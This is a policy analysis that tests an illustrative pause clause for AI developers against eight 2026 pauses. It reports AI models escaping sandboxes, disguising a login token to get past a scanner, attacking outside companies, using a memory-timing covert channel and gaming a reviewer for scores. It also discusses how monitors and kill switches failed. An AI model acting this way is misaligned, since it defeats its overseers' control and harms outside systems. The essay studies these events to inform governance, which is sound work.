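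The June order is the only case in which somebody other than the developer decided on the pause. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic three days after the two models came out and ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), a weak source that cites only "reports", traces the order to talks between Amazon and the White House about researchers who had got Fable 5 to supply information useful in cyberattacks.

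The order had a decider and a consequence, but no published indicator, standard of evidence or release condition. The consequence also reached much further than the wording, because a company that can't tell which customers are foreign nationals has to cut off everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Drafters should therefore ask whether a developer can apply a consequence as narrowly as it is written. Anthropic's customers were using Fable 5 again by 31 August.

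In the other cases, such as OpenAI's long-task model, the companies wrote their own release conditions, usually after stopping. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted them on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as the program ran.

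OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. One of the misses was a command that, if it hadn't timed out, would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. OpenAI may have been right to restore access, but an outside reviewer could reasonably have graded that case differently.

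Anthropic came closer to setting a release condition in advance. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), a security drive that began in April moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer, but the company has not published them.

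OpenAI has ended its September pause and explained the reasons for it. A research model had found a gap in DNS filtering, which blocks websites by refusing to look up their addresses. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

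OpenAI fixed the problems found and resumed training on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the live internet. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

The newest case is Anthropic, which has put off pretraining. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei says the delay will continue if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, and that the extra time has helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems (UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026)).

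### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below was written for this test. Its parties are AI developers, and a law binds them to it and protects them from antitrust claims. In the clause, "hold" means a pause.

> 1. **Start.** If a party's AI system connects to or acts on an outside computer system without authorisation, the party must notify the secretariat within 24 hours of learning this. A 30-day hold begins on the day the party learns it. During a hold the party may not train, release or give tools to the model involved or any newer model, except to test and repair them. Models already on sale stay on sale.
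> 2. **Decision.** A panel of outside experts may end the hold early for all or part of the work. The party must first show, in tests that the panel sets and watches, that the route the system used is closed and that monitors stop further attempts. If the party has not shown this by day 30, the hold continues.
> 3. **Lapse.** A hold lapses on day 90 unless a majority of the panel renews it, for up to 90 days at a time.
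> 4. **Breach.** If the secretariat verifies that another party has carried on work that a hold forbids, a party on hold may resume the same kind of work, on the same scale, until the other party stops.

The indicator is an event because a limit in FLOP could not be tested on these pauses. The companies' accounts of them do not include how much computing power the models took to train. The clause uses "any newer model" instead of "any more capable model" so that an auditor can apply it by checking dates. Both of the panel's questions are about containment because an outsider can test that in weeks, while nobody can yet establish whether the model is well aligned.

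### Running it on the eight pauses

| Pause | Would the clause have applied? | Hold under the clause, if the panel decided on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| US order, June | No | None |
| OpenAI's long-task model | Yes | 30 days from an unpublished date |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes | 30 July to 29 August, or a few days earlier |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Yes | 20 July to 19 August |
| Astra, August | No | Only the Hugging Face hold, until 19 August |
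| OpenAI, September | Yes | 20 September to 20 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Only the September hold, until 20 October |
| Anthropic, November | No | None |

Because the clause responds to incidents, it would have applied to all four pauses that followed one and to none of the others. Its effects would have differed a good deal across those four cases.

The Hugging Face attack came from cybersecurity tests of several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August, day 29 of the hold, it wrote that a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting for their new security controls and that its technical report would follow "in the coming weeks". OpenAI could not have met the panel's conditions for everything by day 30.

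OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one at a time and restarted those that met the new rules. A panel able to release work in parts could likewise have let the secured work go ahead while the rest waited. If it had to approve or reject everything together, it would have faced pressure to approve. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, nine days after the clause's first 30 days would have ended. The clause would have been stricter than OpenAI mainly on ordinary training runs, which OpenAI resumed after two weeks.

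The clause's notice requirement might have made the most difference in the case of the long-task model. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, so the escape probably happened in June or earlier. Under the clause, the secretariat would have known within a day of OpenAI finding out, before the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July.

Whether a hold would have prevented that attack depends on what the panel would have decided. If the hold had started on 1 June and the panel had ended it on day 30, OpenAI's models could have used tools again by 1 July. If OpenAI had failed the panel's tests, the hold would have lasted until 30 August, and cybersecurity tests in July could have gone ahead only under the exception for testing and repair. As written, that exception is wide enough to cover the tests that went wrong. A better draft would let a party run tests during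 a hold only in an environment the panel had checked.

This case is worrying because the model found a flaw in its sandbox within an hour, and it could have done so just as easily to post something dangerous. Some readers would still call it a false alarm, because the model only posted a useful training method that it had been told to keep on Slack. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The clause also does not cover the disguised login token, which stayed within systems that the model was allowed to reach and looks at least as deliberate.

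OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An outside tester had left an internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that there was none. In one case the invented target had the same name as a real website.

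Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the setup and the model, which explained away signs that its targets were real and was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The clause's hold on all training of newer models would have been a blunt response to a tester's mistake. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The evaluations and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, so the clause would have stopped much more work for about as long.

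The panel could have found the two conditions largely met by then. Anthropic had installed a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But Anthropic's own research suggests that the conditions are too narrow. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. If flawed training environments help cause escapes, closing one escape route would not remove that cause.

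A panel could also ask what share of the training environments were flawed. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. Reviewers' errors complicate this measure, because Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, 19 fewer than the clause's initial 30. To resume on 1 October, OpenAI would have had to convince the panel in its own tests. According to The Tribune, the company reported that its agents had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would miss. The panel would have had to decide whether a route that takes some effort counts as closed.

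OpenAI's agents also found a way to pass information between isolated environments through small differences in the timing of a processor's memory, with no network connection or shared files. A strict panel might have extended the hold because of such a channel, since its own monitors might not detect it either. To reach a decision in 11 days, the panel would also have needed more staff and access than METR and Redwood Research had. By 22 October, they had still not verified OpenAI's repairs from their summer review (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

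### Where it misfires

The clause would have started several holds where no pause is on record. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during testing. OpenAI also disclosed two further incidents at outside testers. OpenAI would have been on hold from 20 July to 19 August, Anthropic from 30 July at the latest and Meta from 5 August. Three leading American developers would therefore have been on hold at once for two weeks without anyone deciding on an industry-wide pause, and the panel would have had three urgent cases in the same fortnight.

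In the institute's test of Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a clause that applied only when a model "escapes" would not have covered the case. The wording "without authorisation" does apply, but it requires the testers to write down what the model may do. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to include this in every prompt.

More testing would also mean more holds. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. If that rate stayed the same and the runs were independent, a developer making 10,000 test runs a month would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one break-in each month. At 100,000 runs a month the chance would be 88 per cent, and the developer would be on hold nearly all the time. Better isolation should lower the rate, and Anthropic has since improved its own. A company could also avoid holds by testing less.

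Drafters could require notice of every incident but a hold only when the model got past a working control. The Hugging Face and GitHub post incidents would still have led to holds, because the models found real flaws in their sandboxes. Anthropic's three break-ins would have led only to notices, because the tester had left the connection open. The September incident would be disputed, because the model exploited OpenAI's own configuration error. To avoid a hold, a developer could call almost any weak control broken.

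The clause also does not cover misuse by people. The reported concern behind the June order was that researchers had obtained attack information from Fable 5, and in such a case the model never reaches an outside system on its own. The clause also would not have stopped the Commerce Department from acting under export law, so a developer could be on hold under both the agreement and a government order with quite different conditions.

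### The breach article

There was no agreement to breach in 2026, but Google's case shows how the fourth article could work. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Google had known since May. It would then have hidden an incident and continued training when the clause required it to pause.

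OpenAI's hold began two days later. OpenAI could have asked to resume in proportion to Google's breach, but Google's hold would have started when Google made its disclosure, so there would have been no continuing breach to match. Drafters could instead let OpenAI make up the time Google had gained, but OpenAI would then have been free to restart training just after a model had slipped past its controls and a kill switch had failed.

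If a hold began with a fault in the developer's own systems, a rival's cheating is a poor reason to resume, because the fault is still there. The breach article suits a pause that all parties start together, for example when one of them reaches an agreed level of computing power. For a hold after an incident, penalising the cheating party, perhaps by extending its hold, would be safer than releasing the honest one. The article also covers only parties, so if a Chinese company that had never signed kept training throughout, the clause would give the parties no relief.

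### Changing one choice at a time

The table shows the probable outcome when one part of the clause changes and the others stay the same.

| Pause | Clause as written | Panel votes on whether to start | Panel bears the burden of proof | Critical capability threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-task model | Hold | Probably notice only | Hold ends by day 30 | Nothing |
| Hugging Face | Hold, partly beyond day 30 | Hold, some days later | Hold ends by 19 August | Nothing |
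| Anthropic's evaluations | Hold | Uncertain | Hold ends by 29 August | Nothing |
| Astra, August | Only the Hugging Face hold | Same | Same | Hold from 7 August or 1 September |
| September | Hold | Uncertain | Hold ends by 20 October unless OpenAI shares its tests | Depends on the model's rating |

The first two variations would not have changed the three pauses missing from this table. The threshold variation could have affected one of them, Anthropic's November pause.

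If the panel voted on whether to start each hold, it would almost certainly have started one over the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked another company. It would probably not have stopped a developer's newest models over an unwanted GitHub post. That would have spared the developer a costly hold but removed the only one that might have come before the Hugging Face attack. If the panel took a week to meet, the Hugging Face hold would have started on 27 July instead of 20 July, and OpenAI could have trained in the meantime.

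A vote would give developers more reason to search for incidents, because they could expect a panel to weigh their honesty. As written, the clause would have punished Anthropic for searching 141,000 runs, while a company that never looked would have carried on. Drafters could get part of the same benefit by keeping the automatic start but narrowing the hold when the developer finds the incident itself. Anthropic's hold might then have covered only cyber evaluations and the riskier training environments, which is roughly what Anthropic actually stopped.

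Moving the burden of proof to the panel matters only after day 30, because the hold starts automatically either way. In the Hugging Face case, the panel would have had to show by 19 August, without OpenAI's technical report, that another break-in was likely. The panel would probably have failed, and the hold would have ended even though OpenAI itself kept its largest run paused for nine more days.

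In the September case, the panel's best evidence would have been OpenAI's own tests, in which agents escaped in several ways. OpenAI published those findings only on 23 October, three days after day 30. If the panel bears the burden of proof, a company that attacks its own defences produces evidence against itself, and a company that tests less is less likely to have the clause applied to it. If the developer bears the burden, the same tests help it, because it can show the panel what it found and repaired. This is a strong reason to leave the burden on the developer, as the clause does, at least for a hold that lapses on day 90.

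The day-90 limit weakens that argument for longer holds. A developer that fails the panel's tests can wait for the hold to lapse unless a majority of the panel votes to renew it. Under the clause, OpenAI's Hugging Face hold would have ended on 18 October even if OpenAI had repaired nothing, unless three of the five panel members had voted to renew it.

A clause that used only the Critical threshold would have missed every incident in the table up to the end of August. OpenAI had given no model a Critical rating before 1 September, and the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Anthropic's tests before release also missed the danger, and the company writes that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Those audits looked for bad behaviour rather than capability, but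 a clause that relies on any test before use could miss a danger in the same way.

The threshold would have applied to Astra, which the event trigger covered only because the Hugging Face hold was already running. If "cannot rule out" had been enough to trigger the clause, the hold would have run from 7 August to 6 September. OpenAI said on day 25 of that period that it planned to release Astra soon, so the panel would have had a few days to judge the new safeguards. If the clause had required a confirmed rating, the hold would have begun on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

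A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, and its later flagships were at least that capable. Holding each of them would have meant a near-permanent pause in new models.

For Anthropic, a threshold for AI research would have started a hold on 10 November, when the company told investors it had met its own threshold. The first 30 days would have ended on 10 December, and day 90 would have fallen on 8 February, after Anthropic's planned restart in January. The event trigger missed this case. Both triggers together would have covered six of the eight pauses, leaving the other two, the June order and the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout, to the people who decided them.

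### What hindsight hides

The test favoured the clause, because its trigger was based on the same incidents used to test it. In January 2026 a drafter would probably have copied the companies' capability thresholds, which were the leading template at the time. A trigger built around unauthorised access fits a year of hacking incidents, but it may fit the next danger badly, for instance if a model helps somebody make a pathogen without accessing any computer it shouldn't.

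The record also includes only disclosed pauses. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code, apparently to get higher scores. The public learned of this, and of the April freeze on training environments, on 31 August. Other companies may have paused for similar reasons without disclosing it, or had incidents and not paused. The ratio of four incidents to one threshold is therefore based only on what became public, and incidents that hurt outsiders are more likely to become public than worrying test scores.

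The record also doesn't show whether any pause was long enough. No disaster followed the 11-day pause in September, but perhaps none would have followed without it. The clause would have added as many as 19 days to that pause and perhaps two weeks of delay to the ordinary training runs in July and August, but nobody can say what the extra time would have prevented. Only the burden is partly known, from OpenAI's statement that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

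Companies would also have behaved differently under a binding clause. The clause runs from the day a party learns of an incident, and the parties themselves supplied every such date in this test. In 2026 OpenAI could describe how its agents escaped, and Anthropic could admit that its audits had failed, without either admission stopping any work. If a panel could use such statements to extend a hold, lawyers would review them before publication, and the next technical report would probably disclose less.
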